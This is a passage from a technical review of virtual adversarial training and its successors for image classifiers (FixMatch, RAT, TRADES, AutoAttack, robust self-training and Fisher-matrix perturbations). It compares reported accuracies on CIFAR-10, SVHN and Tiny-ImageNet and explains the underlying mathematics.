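| Mean Teacher | 32.32% | 9.19% | 3.42% |
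| FixMatch with VAT perturbations | 32.26% | – | – |
| UDA | 8.82% | 4.88% | 2.46% |
| FixMatch | 5.07% | 4.26% | 2.28% |

With 250 labels, VAT's error was seven times FixMatch's, and only three points lower than that of a network that used strong augmentation and no unlabelled images.

The most informative row combines FixMatch with VAT. Sohn and colleagues kept the FixMatch procedure but replaced its strong alterations with VAT's perturbations, and the error rose from 5.07 to 32.26 per cent. They also lowered the confidence threshold to 0.5 for this variant, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but a difference of 27 points is hard to attribute to the threshold. FixMatch's way of choosing labels lowered VAT's error by less than four points, so most of FixMatch's advantage came from the type of alteration.

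Weak alterations alone are not enough. When Sohn and colleagues used them for both copies of an image, accuracy peaked at 45 per cent and then fell to 12 per cent.

With 4,000 labels, FixMatch had an error of 4.26 per cent, compared with the 13.13 per cent that Oliver and colleagues measured for VAT with the entropy term. The two studies used the same network architecture but different training procedures. Mean Teacher's error fell from 15.87 per cent in Oliver and colleagues' study to 9.19 per cent in the FixMatch study, so better training accounts for a good part of the progress. VAT might also have improved with the newer training.

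In the expansion argument, strong augmentation connects images that a small ball can't. A dog photographed at a slight angle may be far from an upright dog in pixel distance but only one rotation away. People supply the knowledge that such images belong together when they choose the alterations, and it doesn't carry over to other kinds of data. Sohn and colleagues included VAT in their tests because it works on any continuous input.

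### Searching for the worst transformation

FixMatch picks its alterations at random, or nearly so, which leaves open whether worst-case alterations from this better set of changes would outperform random ones. Suzuki and Sato tested this with a method they call RAT, which applies VAT's search to image transformations. Let f(x, φ) be the image x after a transformation with parameters φ (phi), such as the angle of a rotation. The transformation must be differentiable in φ, and some value of φ must leave the image unchanged. The gradient of the KL divergence is zero at this value, as it is at r = 0 in VAT, so RAT also uses one power iteration to estimate the most damaging φ. VAT is the special case f(x, φ) = x + φ.

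The main version of RAT combined VAT's additive perturbation with affine transformations, which shift, scale, rotate and shear the image. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, RAT had an error of 11.70 per cent, compared with 12.71 per cent for random choices of the same transformations and 13.68 per cent for VAT alone. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, RAT's error was 3.10 per cent, compared with 6.06 per cent for the random choices and 5.32 per cent for VAT. Gradually increasing the size of the changes lowered RAT's error to 11.26 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.86 per cent on SVHN.

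The search helped on both data sets, but the comparison exaggerates its benefit for transformations. The random version also replaced VAT's perturbation with random noise, so it lost the advantage of VAT as well. It used the settings that suited RAT and was not tuned separately. An affine transformation has only six parameters, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. A random direction in six dimensions is much closer to the worst one, so the benefit of searching over affine transformations alone may be small. Despite the random noise and the lack of tuning, random transformations beat VAT on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the choice of what to vary can matter more than the search.

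A worst-case search also needs a more careful choice of transformations. Suzuki and Sato tried a flow field, which can move every pixel separately and so is far more flexible than an affine transformation. The error on CIFAR-10 rose to 14.27 per cent, higher than with VAT alone. They attribute this to the flow field breaking up the structure of objects. Random sampling might seldom produce an image distorted in this way, but a search for the largest change in the prediction is likely to find one.

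### Pretraining and domain adaptation

Pretraining is another way to manage with few labels. Oliver and colleagues first trained their standard network on ImageNet, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, and then continued training on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. This gave an error of 12.09 per cent, lower than any method that used unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of object, but removing 252 similar classes raised the error only to 12.91 per cent, about level with VAT plus the entropy term. They couldn't get convincing results on SVHN, whose house numbers look very different from ImageNet photographs.

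The 2018 test used a small network and labelled data for pretraining. Engineers can now often start from networks pretrained without labels, and *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (Rangwani, 2024) describes such pretraining followed by fine-tuning as the general trend. This weakens the case for training a network from scratch with VAT, but fine-tuning can also include a smoothing penalty.

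VAT is still used for domain adaptation, where a classifier has labelled data from one source and must work on unlabelled data from another. For example, a classifier of physical activities may have labelled sensor recordings from some people's devices but only unlabelled recordings from other people's. Rangwani's thesis includes a 2021 method that uses virtual adversarial perturbations to help choose a few examples from the new source for a person to label.

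Ott and Mutschler (2026), in *CPDA*, apply VAT to time series such as motion-sensor recordings and brain signals. Their method matches the network's internal features for each class between an original data source and a new, unlabelled one. It assigns the new examples to classes using the network's own predictions, which a VAT penalty stabilises. On a benchmark for recognising human activities, CPDA reached 81.82 per cent accuracy with a convolutional network. The closest of about 30 rivals was DIRT-T, a 2018 method that combines VAT with entropy minimisation, at 80.11 per cent. With a different network, DIRT-T was ahead by 0.1 points. Both methods contain VAT, so these figures don't measure its contribution, but they show that a 2018 system built around it was still competitive on this kind of data in 2026.

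## TRADES and the multi-step attacker

Strong augmentation overtook VAT at reducing test errors but does little against an attacker. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added two popular augmentation schemes to robust training on CIFAR-10 and saw essentially no improvement. Other researchers sought robustness by keeping VAT's penalty and searching harder for the perturbation. The best-known method of this kind is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

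### Splitting the robust error

An input counts towards the *robust error* if any perturbation within ε, including none at all, makes the classifier wrong. Either the classifier is wrong about the unaltered input, or it is right but a perturbation can carry the input across the decision boundary. Hence

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. In the earlier example of 1,000 test images, the robust error of 62 per cent splits into an ordinary error of 2 per cent and a boundary error of 60 per cent.

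Reducing one part can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no ordinary error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always gives the same label has an ordinary error of 50 per cent, and its robust error is the same because no perturbation changes its output.

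To turn the boundary error into something a network can minimise, take two classes and let the sign of a score f(x) decide between them. Then

boundary error
≤ share of all inputs within ε of the boundary
= average of max 1[f(x) and f(x + r) have different signs]
≤ average of max φ(f(x) f(x + r) / λ).

The maximum is over perturbations r within ε, and 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Training can't use this count directly because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The function φ is a smooth substitute that never falls below the count, such as log₂(1 + e^−a), and λ can be any positive number. With λ = 1 and a score of 2 at x, φ is 0.18 if the score at x + r is 1, but 3.07 if it is −1. The last line compares two predictions of the same model, so it needs no label.

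For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a multi-class loss. In the form now in general use, TRADES minimises

loss on the correct label + β × max D[p(·|x), p(·|x + r)],

averaged over the training inputs. The weight β (beta) does the job of α in the common template. Zhang and colleagues proved that no tighter bound of their kind holds for all data distributions, but the proof covers two classes, and the multi-class version is a heuristic. As Carmon and colleagues noticed, the TRADES paper and its code even put the two predictions in the KL divergence in opposite orders.

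The first inequality also drops the boundary error's condition that the classifier gets the input right, so the penalty stabilises wrong predictions as well as correct ones. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) lists this as a problem with TRADES. It describes a later method, MART, which treats correctly and wrongly classified inputs separately and adds a further penalty for the latter.

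### The VAT penalty with a longer search

TRADES and VAT use nearly the same penalty. They differ mainly in how they search for r and which predictions they adjust.

| | VAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Fewer test errors | Robustness |
| Radius for CIFAR-10 | L2, up to 10, on preprocessed inputs | L-infinity, 0.031, on pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Search | One power iteration | Ten projected gradient steps |
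| Penalty adjusts | Prediction at x + r | Predictions at x and x + r |

The TRADES and VAT radii use different norms and input scales, so they aren't directly comparable. A TRADES perturbation can change every pixel value by 0.031, or about eight brightness levels, which gives it an L2 norm of 1.7. People can still easily recognise such an image, unlike one perturbed at VAT's best radius.

Each step of the TRADES search moves every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction given by the sign of the KL divergence's gradient, keeping it within the permitted range. Five steps are enough to reach the edge of that range from its centre, so the search's ten steps leave room to change direction.

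The gradient of the divergence is zero at x, so a search that started there would never move and the penalty would always be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the radius. The gradient there is tiny, but this doesn't matter because each step uses only the signs of the gradient's components. The first step resembles VAT's power iteration, except that it takes the signs of the gradient instead of rescaling it. The later steps use gradients computed further from x, where the curvature at x approximates the divergence poorly.

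A random start can still make the predicted class more probable. The gradient then points towards even greater confidence, which may raise the divergence only slightly. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, avoided this by treating the model's top class as the label and running an ordinary attack against it. In their experiments, this worked better than searching for the perturbation that maximised the KL divergence, though they still used that divergence as the training penalty.

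The last row of the table matters most when labels are missing. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 at x and 0.6 at x + r. VAT keeps the 0.9 fixed and raises the 0.6. TRADES also lowers the 0.9, and only the loss on the correct label counteracts this, which unlabelled images don't have. When Uesato and colleagues let the penalty adjust both predictions on unlabelled images, the network learned to give every class the same probability on them, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Fixing the prediction at x prevented this, and both versions worked with labelled images.

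### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues compared several training methods at a radius of 0.031, using a 20-step PGD attack. Their main baseline was the multi-step adversarial training of Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018).

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing penalty with Gaussian noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 95.34% | 0% |
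| Multi-step adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Random noise gave almost no protection here, but it can help if the final classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, as in randomised smoothing. Carmon and colleagues trained a network with a KL penalty on Gaussian noise and 500,000 extra images. They certified 63.8 per cent accuracy against any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value, a quarter of the usual radius.

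Raising β gives diminishing returns. With a smaller network, Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 1, which increased accuracy under attack from 26.5 to 44.7 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6.0 points under attack and lowered ordinary accuracy by a further 5.3 points. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, raising β across its whole range lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.25 points.

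Part of TRADES's lead over the baseline came from better training settings. Uesato and colleagues retrained the baseline with the shorter schedule used for TRADES and a slightly more efficient attack, and its accuracy under 20 steps rose from 47.04 to 52.93 per cent. TRADES scored 57.11 per cent in their test, so more than half of the original gap disappeared. Under a much stronger attack, which tries each wrong class in turn, TRADES still led by 52.58 per cent to 47.10. The penalty therefore seems to help, but less than the first comparison suggested.

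### AutoAttack

Adding steps does not necessarily make an attack much stronger. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of TRADES only from 56.61 to 56.43 per cent. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified the fixed step size and the use of the cross-entropy loss as two weaknesses of standard PGD.

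When a network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the network's answers. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by another gap between scores, so the constant cancels. One published network kept 79.67 per cent accuracy under their attack with cross-entropy, but only 41.16 per cent with the new loss.

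Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts automatically.
- The same search with the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks that had no random component. Accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. For TRADES, accuracy fell from 56.43 to 53.08 per cent. The attack with the new loss lowered it to 53.10 per cent on its own, so the other three had almost no further effect. The baseline of Madry and colleagues fell by a similar amount, from 47.04 to 44.04 per cent, which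 left TRADES about nine points ahead.

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard had more than 120 models. The leaderboard also lists each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack, because AutoAttack can miss adversarial perturbations. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, call it a minimal test.

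Results from different papers are comparable only if the radius, norm, network and training data match. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, for example, even multi-step training with averaged weights scored below the 2019 TRADES network, which came from a different training setup. Wei and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5, so their results can't be compared directly with those measured under a different norm or radius.

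### Why unlabelled images help

Networks trained for robustness overfit badly. Uesato and colleagues point out that multi-step adversarial training reaches nearly 100 per cent accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, but only 46 per cent on the test images. Accuracy on unaltered test images is 87 per cent, so most of the failures under attack are unstable predictions on images the network would otherwise get right. Measuring stability needs no labels, so additional unlabelled images can help.

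Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. each prove a version of this for two classes that form Gaussian clouds in many dimensions. A few labelled points give a rough direction that separates the clouds. Its errors in different coordinates mostly cancel on an ordinary input, but an adversary with an L-infinity limit can exploit all of them at once. Averaging over many more points reduces these errors. The rough direction can be used to guess labels for the extra points, because the guesses are right more often than wrong. In Carmon et al.'s analysis, the number of points needed grows at the same rate as with true labels, but the constant in the guarantee is 72 times as large.

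In the experiments, missing labels reduced accuracy much less. Uesato and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and reached 32.5 per cent accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent when those images had their true labels. Even when 48 per cent of the guessed labels were wrong, adding the images improved accuracy by 6.3 points. On SVHN with a radius of 4/255, Carmon and colleagues raised accuracy under attack from 75.3 to 86.0 per cent by adding 531,000 unlabelled images. Using the true labels added only another 0.4 points.

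Both groups then added new images to the full CIFAR-10 training set. They used classifiers to select suitable images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by web searches. Croce and Hein later tested the resulting networks.

| Network | Extra unlabelled images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Originally reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
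| TRADES | None | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 200,000 | 86.46% | 56.30% | 56.03% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |

The extra images account for only part of the improvement by Uesato and colleagues. With a 34-layer network, the same depth as in TRADES, 200,000 extra images raised accuracy under their strongest attack by 0.77 points. Increasing the depth to 106 layers added another 2.95 points. The 34-layer network did worse than TRADES when trained with 500,000 extra images, which they attribute to more images from outside the ten classes.

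Carmon and colleagues, by contrast, improved on TRADES by about seven points with 500,000 images and a network of only 28 layers. They had trained the classifier that selected the images to recognise an eleventh class, "none of these", so better selection may explain some of the difference. Their training method, *robust self-training*, first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and uses it to label the new ones, then trains a second network on all the images with the TRADES objective. The guessed labels give the second network a target for its predictions at x, so it can't settle on equal probabilities for every class.

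### VAT under attack

Uesato and colleagues also compared the ten-step search with a version of VAT. They replaced VAT's power iteration with a single sign step of length ε, because power iteration is designed for an L2 limit. With the full set of unlabelled images, accuracy under attack was 6.4 points higher with the ten-step search than with this version of VAT on CIFAR-10, and 1.6 points higher on SVHN.

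VAT still beat training on the labelled images alone, by about 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN. Its single step gave about half of the ten-step method's improvement on CIFAR-10 and about nine-tenths on SVHN. The SVHN radius was only 0.01, roughly a third of the CIFAR-10 radius, and a single step is more accurate over a shorter distance.

In contrast, Carmon and colleagues found that their adaptations of VAT gave only a limited benefit over training on labelled images, and that robust self-training was 3 to 6 points more accurate. Both groups adapted VAT, so neither comparison tests the original L2 method. Uesato and colleagues also used a 20-step attack that their own paper shows to be too weak. Their best network was 63.65 per cent accurate under that attack, but 56.30 per cent accurate under the strongest one. The evidence favours a longer search when robustness is the goal, but it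 doesn't show how VAT would perform under AutoAttack.

### Making the loss easier to search

A ten-step search makes training about ten times slower. Some methods try to avoid this by changing the shape of the loss so that a few gradients describe it across the whole permitted region. One-step adversarial training approximates the loss at x + r by loss(x) + g·r, where g is the input gradient. This approximation has error e(r). Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the loss can rise by at most ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|, the increase predicted for the sign step, plus the largest value of |e(r)|. If both terms are small, no permitted perturbation can raise the loss much.

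Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the largest |e(r)| and the size of g·r at the same r. They still search for this r, but need fewer steps because the loss becomes nearly linear during training. Their network scored 52.84 per cent under AutoAttack, almost level with TRADES, and 86.28 per cent on unaltered images, 1.4 points above TRADES. It was the only network in Croce and Hein's main comparison whose originally reported robust accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. Qin and colleagues had already tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

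*Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2018) replaces the search with a penalty on the change in the loss gradient between x and a nearby point x + hz, where z is close to the sign-step direction. For small h, this change is approximately h times the loss's Hessian multiplied by z, the same kind of estimate that VAT uses for the KL divergence. Two of the paper's networks scored 38.50 and 33.70 per cent under AutoAttack, below the 44.04 per cent of ordinary multi-step training. The penalty measures curvature along only one direction near x, so the loss can still bend elsewhere in the permitted region. It also does not penalise g itself, so even a perfectly linear loss can be steep.

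*TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) is a recent penalty that needs no search. It combines curvature with sensitivity in the direction where the density of the training data changes fastest. Its theory bounds how far average outputs move when the data distribution shifts, but does not bound the error rate under attack.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Zhang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network classified 95.29 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 84.92 per cent for their TRADES-trained network. The TRADES network therefore made about 1,000 more mistakes on the 10,000 images.

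*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the two goals are inherently in tension, and proves that a trade-off exists in a simple setting. To construct such a setting, suppose one feature of the input matches the label 90 per cent of the time and is too large for a small perturbation to reverse. Another 40,000 independent features each have a mean of +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average identifies the class more than 99.99 per cent of the time, but an adversary who can shift each feature by 0.04 can reverse it. However much training data is available, a classifier that relies on the average is almost perfect only when nobody attacks it, while one that uses only the large feature is 90 per cent accurate with or without an attack.

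The striped example of Zhang and colleagues is less relevant to photographs, because its perturbations change the correct label. People still recognise the objects in CIFAR-10 images after perturbations of up to 8/255, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. For the Gaussian clouds studied by Carmon and colleagues, one classifier does well on both measures, but finding it takes far more data than ordinary accuracy requires.

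The CIFAR-10 results of Carmon and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data explains at least part of the accuracy that robust training loses on unaltered images. With 500,000 extra images, accuracy rose on both unaltered and attacked images, which could not happen if the trade-off were fixed. But the robust network still misclassified about 10 per cent of unaltered test images, compared with 4 per cent for the ordinary network used to guess labels for the extra images. The returns also diminished, with the first 100,000 images giving about half the gain in robustness, although Carmon and colleagues warn that their training settings make this trend hard to judge.

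## Computing the most sensitive direction from the Fisher matrix

VAT searches for a damaging perturbation by power iteration, while TRADES takes ten gradient steps. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that, under certain conditions, a search by gradient steps is a power iteration. For a classifier with few classes, one can also compute the most sensitive direction exactly, without a search.

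### When gradient steps become power iteration

The theorem concerns piecewise linear networks. ReLU units divide the input space into cells, and within each cell the network's scores are a linear function of the input. Let f(x) be the vector of scores and J its Jacobian at x. If the ball of radius ε around x lies inside one cell, then f(x + r) − f(x) = Jr exactly for every r in which ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose PGD looks for the r that moves the scores furthest, measured by the length ‖Jr‖. The gradient of this length is JᵀJr/‖Jr‖. Each step adds a multiple of the gradient to r and returns the result to the ball. The larger the step, the less the old r matters, and with an unlimited step size the update becomes

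r ← ε JᵀJr / ‖JᵀJr‖.

This is power iteration on the matrix JᵀJ. Its dominant eigenvector is the input direction that J stretches most, and the stretching factor is the largest *singular value* of J, σ₁. The penalty on the distance between the scores is εσ₁. With a finite step size, each update keeps part of the old direction. Under an L2 limit, this slows the search but doesn't change the direction it approaches.

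In the toy cat-and-dog classifier, the rows of J are (3, 4) and (0, 0), so JᵀJ has the rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Starting from r = (0.1, 0), one update gives (0.06, 0.08). This perturbation moves the "cat" score by 0.5, the product of ε = 0.1 and σ₁ = 5.

VAT instead applies power iteration to H, which also depends on the model's confidence. JᵀJ doesn't depend on confidence, and in the toy classifier its largest eigenvalue is 25 for every input. A network therefore can't lower a penalty on score distances just by becoming more confident. But the penalty also applies to changes that raise every score equally, even though they leave the prediction the same.

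*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang et al.) bounds the largest eigenvalue of H by σ₁² times the largest value of p(1 − p) among the classes. The bound needs another factor of 2. For instance, the toy classifier's predictions stay the same if "cat" gets the score 1.5x₁ + 2x₂ and "dog" gets the negative of this. At x = (0, 0), the largest eigenvalue is still 6.25, but σ₁² is now 12.5, so the printed bound is only 3.1.

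Roth and colleagues proved their theorem for L1, L2 and L-infinity limits on the input, combined with any of the same three norms on the scores. For some combinations, such as an L-infinity limit on the input with the L2 norm on the scores, finding the largest possible score change is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always works. The theorem shows that two search procedures take the same steps, but it doesn't guarantee that either finds the worst perturbation.

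The theorem also doesn't exactly cover the usual cross-entropy loss. With that loss, each step sends the difference between the prediction and the label backwards through the network, instead of the change in the scores used in the theorem.

### How closely real networks follow the theorem

Roth and colleagues tested the connection on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger residual network. They compared PGD adversarial training with a direct penalty on σ₁, which they computed by power iteration at each training image. They chose the penalty's strength so that both methods gave the same accuracy on unaltered images. The two methods take about the same amount of computation.

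Both methods greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, measured at 200 test images. Perturbations from a ten-step attack aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors and progressively less with later ones, but not in a network with random weights. Roth and colleagues' plots of accuracy under attack against ε show the two methods to be equally robust, and far more robust than ordinary training. They used ten-step PGD and report that longer attacks led to the same conclusions, but they did not use a combined test such as AutoAttack.

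An older penalty, which limits the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, barely improved robustness. The product of these values is an upper bound on σ₁ for every possible input, but it can be very loose. A good classifier is nearly constant around the images of each class and changes sharply between classes, so a limit that applies everywhere mostly constrains regions that contain no images.

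In practice, the ball almost never fits inside one cell, but the theorem is still a good approximation if J stays roughly constant across the ball. Roth and colleagues found that it did in networks trained with PGD or with the σ₁ penalty, up to the radius used in training, but the ordinary network was much less linear. The theorem therefore describes a network well towards the end of robust training and less well at the start. Extending the proof to balls that cross cell boundaries is difficult, because the effect of each crossing depends on the particular weights.

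### The eigenvector from a C by C matrix

Power iteration only approximates the dominant eigenvector. Wei and colleagues compute it exactly, using the low rank of the Fisher matrix. Let n be the number of inputs and C the number of classes. For each class k, let qₖ be the gradient of ln p(k|x) with respect to x, a vector of length n. The vectors √p(k|x) qₖ form the columns of an n by C matrix A, and the n by n Fisher matrix is F = AAᵀ.

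Multiplying in the other order gives B = AᵀA, which has only C rows and C columns. Suppose v is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue λ, so that AᵀAv = λv. Multiplying both sides by A gives

AAᵀ(Av) = λ(Av), or F(Av) = λ(Av).

So if λ is not zero, Av is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. All the nonzero eigenvalues of F arise in this way, so multiplying the dominant eigenvector of the small matrix by A gives the dominant eigenvector of F.

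For the toy classifier at x = (0, 0), the gradients are (1.5, 2) for "cat" and (−1.5, −2) for "dog", and each label has a probability of 0.5. B has the rows (3.125, −3.125) and (−3.125, 3.125). Its dominant eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 6.25. Multiplying this eigenvector by A gives (1.5, 2), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8), the same direction that power iteration found earlier. With two inputs and two classes, B is the same size as the Fisher matrix, but for CIFAR-10 the method replaces a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with a 10 × 10 one.

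### What the exact answer costs

Wei and colleagues estimate that the small matrix reduces the work from about Cn² + n³ operations to nC² + C³. This estimate excludes the network's own computation. Forming A takes one backward pass per class to compute that class's gradient. A power iteration needs only one weighted combination of these gradients, which a single backward pass computes directly.

The table compares the two approaches for one input. The last column assumes a language model that chooses among 100,000 word fragments.

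| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes (C) | 10 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Backward passes, exact eigenvector | 10 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Backward passes, one power iteration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entries in the C by C matrix | 100 | 40,000 | 10 billion |

On CIFAR-10, computing the exact eigenvector takes ten backward passes, as many as the ten-step search in TRADES. The passes for the eigenvector all start from the same x, so they can run in parallel, whereas each step of a PGD search depends on the result of the previous one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, the gradients for a batch of 32 images contain about 79 million numbers. For the language model, the C by C matrix alone would take up 40 gigabytes for every word fragment the model predicts.

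Once the gradients are in memory, some methods of using them need less computation than a full decomposition. Zhang and colleagues note that T power iterations with the stored gradients take about TnC operations. With T = 10 on Tiny-ImageNet, this is about 25 million operations, compared with 500 million for forming and decomposing B. They also consider trying random vectors and keeping the one with the greatest effect. A random vector in the full input space almost never lies near the dominant eigenvector, so they run this search on the C by C matrix instead.

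When there are many classes, the computation can use a random sample of them. Zhao and colleagues drew classes according to the model's probabilities, using about a fifth as many draws as there were classes. On ImageNet, this cut the time for their power iteration, which uses a separate gradient for each class, from 48 seconds to 3, and they saw no loss in attack strength. Sampling works because a class with almost no probability contributes almost nothing to F. It might also help with language models, since most word fragments are very improbable at any given point in a text, although one ordinary power iteration would still take much less computation.

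### Results under attack

Wei and colleagues call their method *structured confidence perturbation* (SCP). It sets each entry of r to ε times the sign of the corresponding entry of the eigenvector, with ε = 8/255. The network is then trained on an equal mixture of unaltered and perturbed images with their correct labels. SCP is therefore adversarial training that finds perturbations without using the label, and it has no smoothing penalty.

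The eigenvector is the worst small perturbation under an L2 limit, and taking the sign of each of its entries gives a perturbation for an L-infinity limit. This sign step is still the best choice with two classes, because F then has a single sensitive direction, but it is only a heuristic with more classes. The exact problem is then one of the NP-hard combinations in Roth and colleagues' theorem.

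Wei and colleagues also tested a simpler method, *single point perturbation* (SPP), which needs no eigenvectors. It takes several sign steps to increase the sum of the loss on the correct label and the KL divergence from the original prediction. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that changes the label, rather than keeping to a fixed radius.

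| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner, 10 steps | Median largest eigenvalue of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87% | 62.37% | 46.20% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 64.93% | 48.74% | 0.301 |
| SPP | 81.90% | 70.15% | 60.33% | 0.113 |
| SCP | 82.69% | 70.47% | 55.25% | 0.029 |

SCP was 5.5 points more accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack and 2 points more accurate on unaltered images. With the deeper ResNet-50, its lead under AutoAttack grew to 7.8 points (72.50 against 64.69 per cent). But on ResNet-18, SPP was only 0.3 points behind SCP under AutoAttack and 5 points ahead under Carlini–Wagner. Most of the improvement over TRADES therefore doesn't require computing an eigenvector.

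These AutoAttack scores use an L2 limit of 0.5, so they aren't comparable with scores under the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 can change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2 brightness levels out of 255, or a single value by 127. The L-infinity limit rules out the large change to a single value but allows perturbations with more than three times the L2 length. The networks trained on L-infinity perturbations, so the test doesn't measure how well they resist the kind they saw in training. Single-step training can collapse completely at this radius, but 70 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack makes that unlikely here.

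The median largest eigenvalue of F under SCP was a tenth of that under TRADES and a fifth of that under PGD training. The largest eigenvalue was at most 0.01 for 45 per cent of images under SCP, compared with 34 per cent under PGD and 24 per cent under TRADES. SCP therefore reduces sensitivity in the direction it targets. However, the eigenvalue is an unreliable guide to robustness, since TRADES did better than PGD training under both attacks despite having a median twice as high. TRADES may have the higher median because its penalty also lowers confidence on unaltered images, which raises the eigenvalue.

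### Where the method does worse

On Tiny-ImageNet, SCP was slightly less accurate than SPP. With ResNet-18, SCP's accuracy was 33.49 per cent on unaltered images and 23.20 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 34.43 and 24.30 per cent for SPP. SCP was also less accurate than SPP with the two deeper networks.

Wei and colleagues' algorithm sums over every class, weighted by the model's own probabilities, so it computes the Fisher matrix exactly. This makes it hard to accept their suggestion that having 200 classes makes the estimate noisier. Their other suggestions are more convincing. A network that fits the data poorly may have a less stable dominant direction, and SPP can correct its perturbation over several steps, while SCP takes only one. A sign step may also approximate the best L-infinity perturbation less well when there are up to 199 sensitive directions.

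All the training methods did worse on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to training from scratch on CIFAR-10, since vision transformers usually need much more data. They also found that the average length of the input gradient varied more from batch to batch than in other networks (a relative variation of 0.345, compared with 0.247 for ResNet-18). The dominant direction of F was also less stable, which matters particularly for a method that relies on that direction at a single point.

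This result is hard to reconcile with the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which shares two authors with the SCP paper. They used bounds on each type of layer to predict that the vision transformer would be the most robust of four architectures and DenseNet-121 the least. In the SCP experiments, DenseNet-121 reached 69.79 per cent under AutoAttack and the transformer did badly. Zhang and colleagues warn that bounds on an architecture don't account for the weights learned in training.

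### Which way along the eigenvector

An exact decomposition, like VAT's power iteration, does not determine the sign of the eigenvector, and SCP's published algorithm does not include a step to choose it. The sign matters for SCP because it trains on the correct label. Suppose the toy classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "cat", so the loss is 0.105. With ε = 0.1, the sign step towards "dog" raises the loss to 0.202. The opposite step lowers it to 0.054, so SCP would train on an image that is easier than the original.

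Zhao and colleagues had solved this problem in their attack by reversing the perturbation whenever it failed to raise the loss. That check adds one forward pass, which takes little computation compared with ten backward passes. An arbitrary sign could help in one-step adversarial training, where the perturbation can reveal information about the correct label, because a perturbation that may point either way should reveal less. Wei and colleagues did not compare SCP with and without a choice of sign, so the effect of that choice on their results is unknown.

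### Penalising the trace instead

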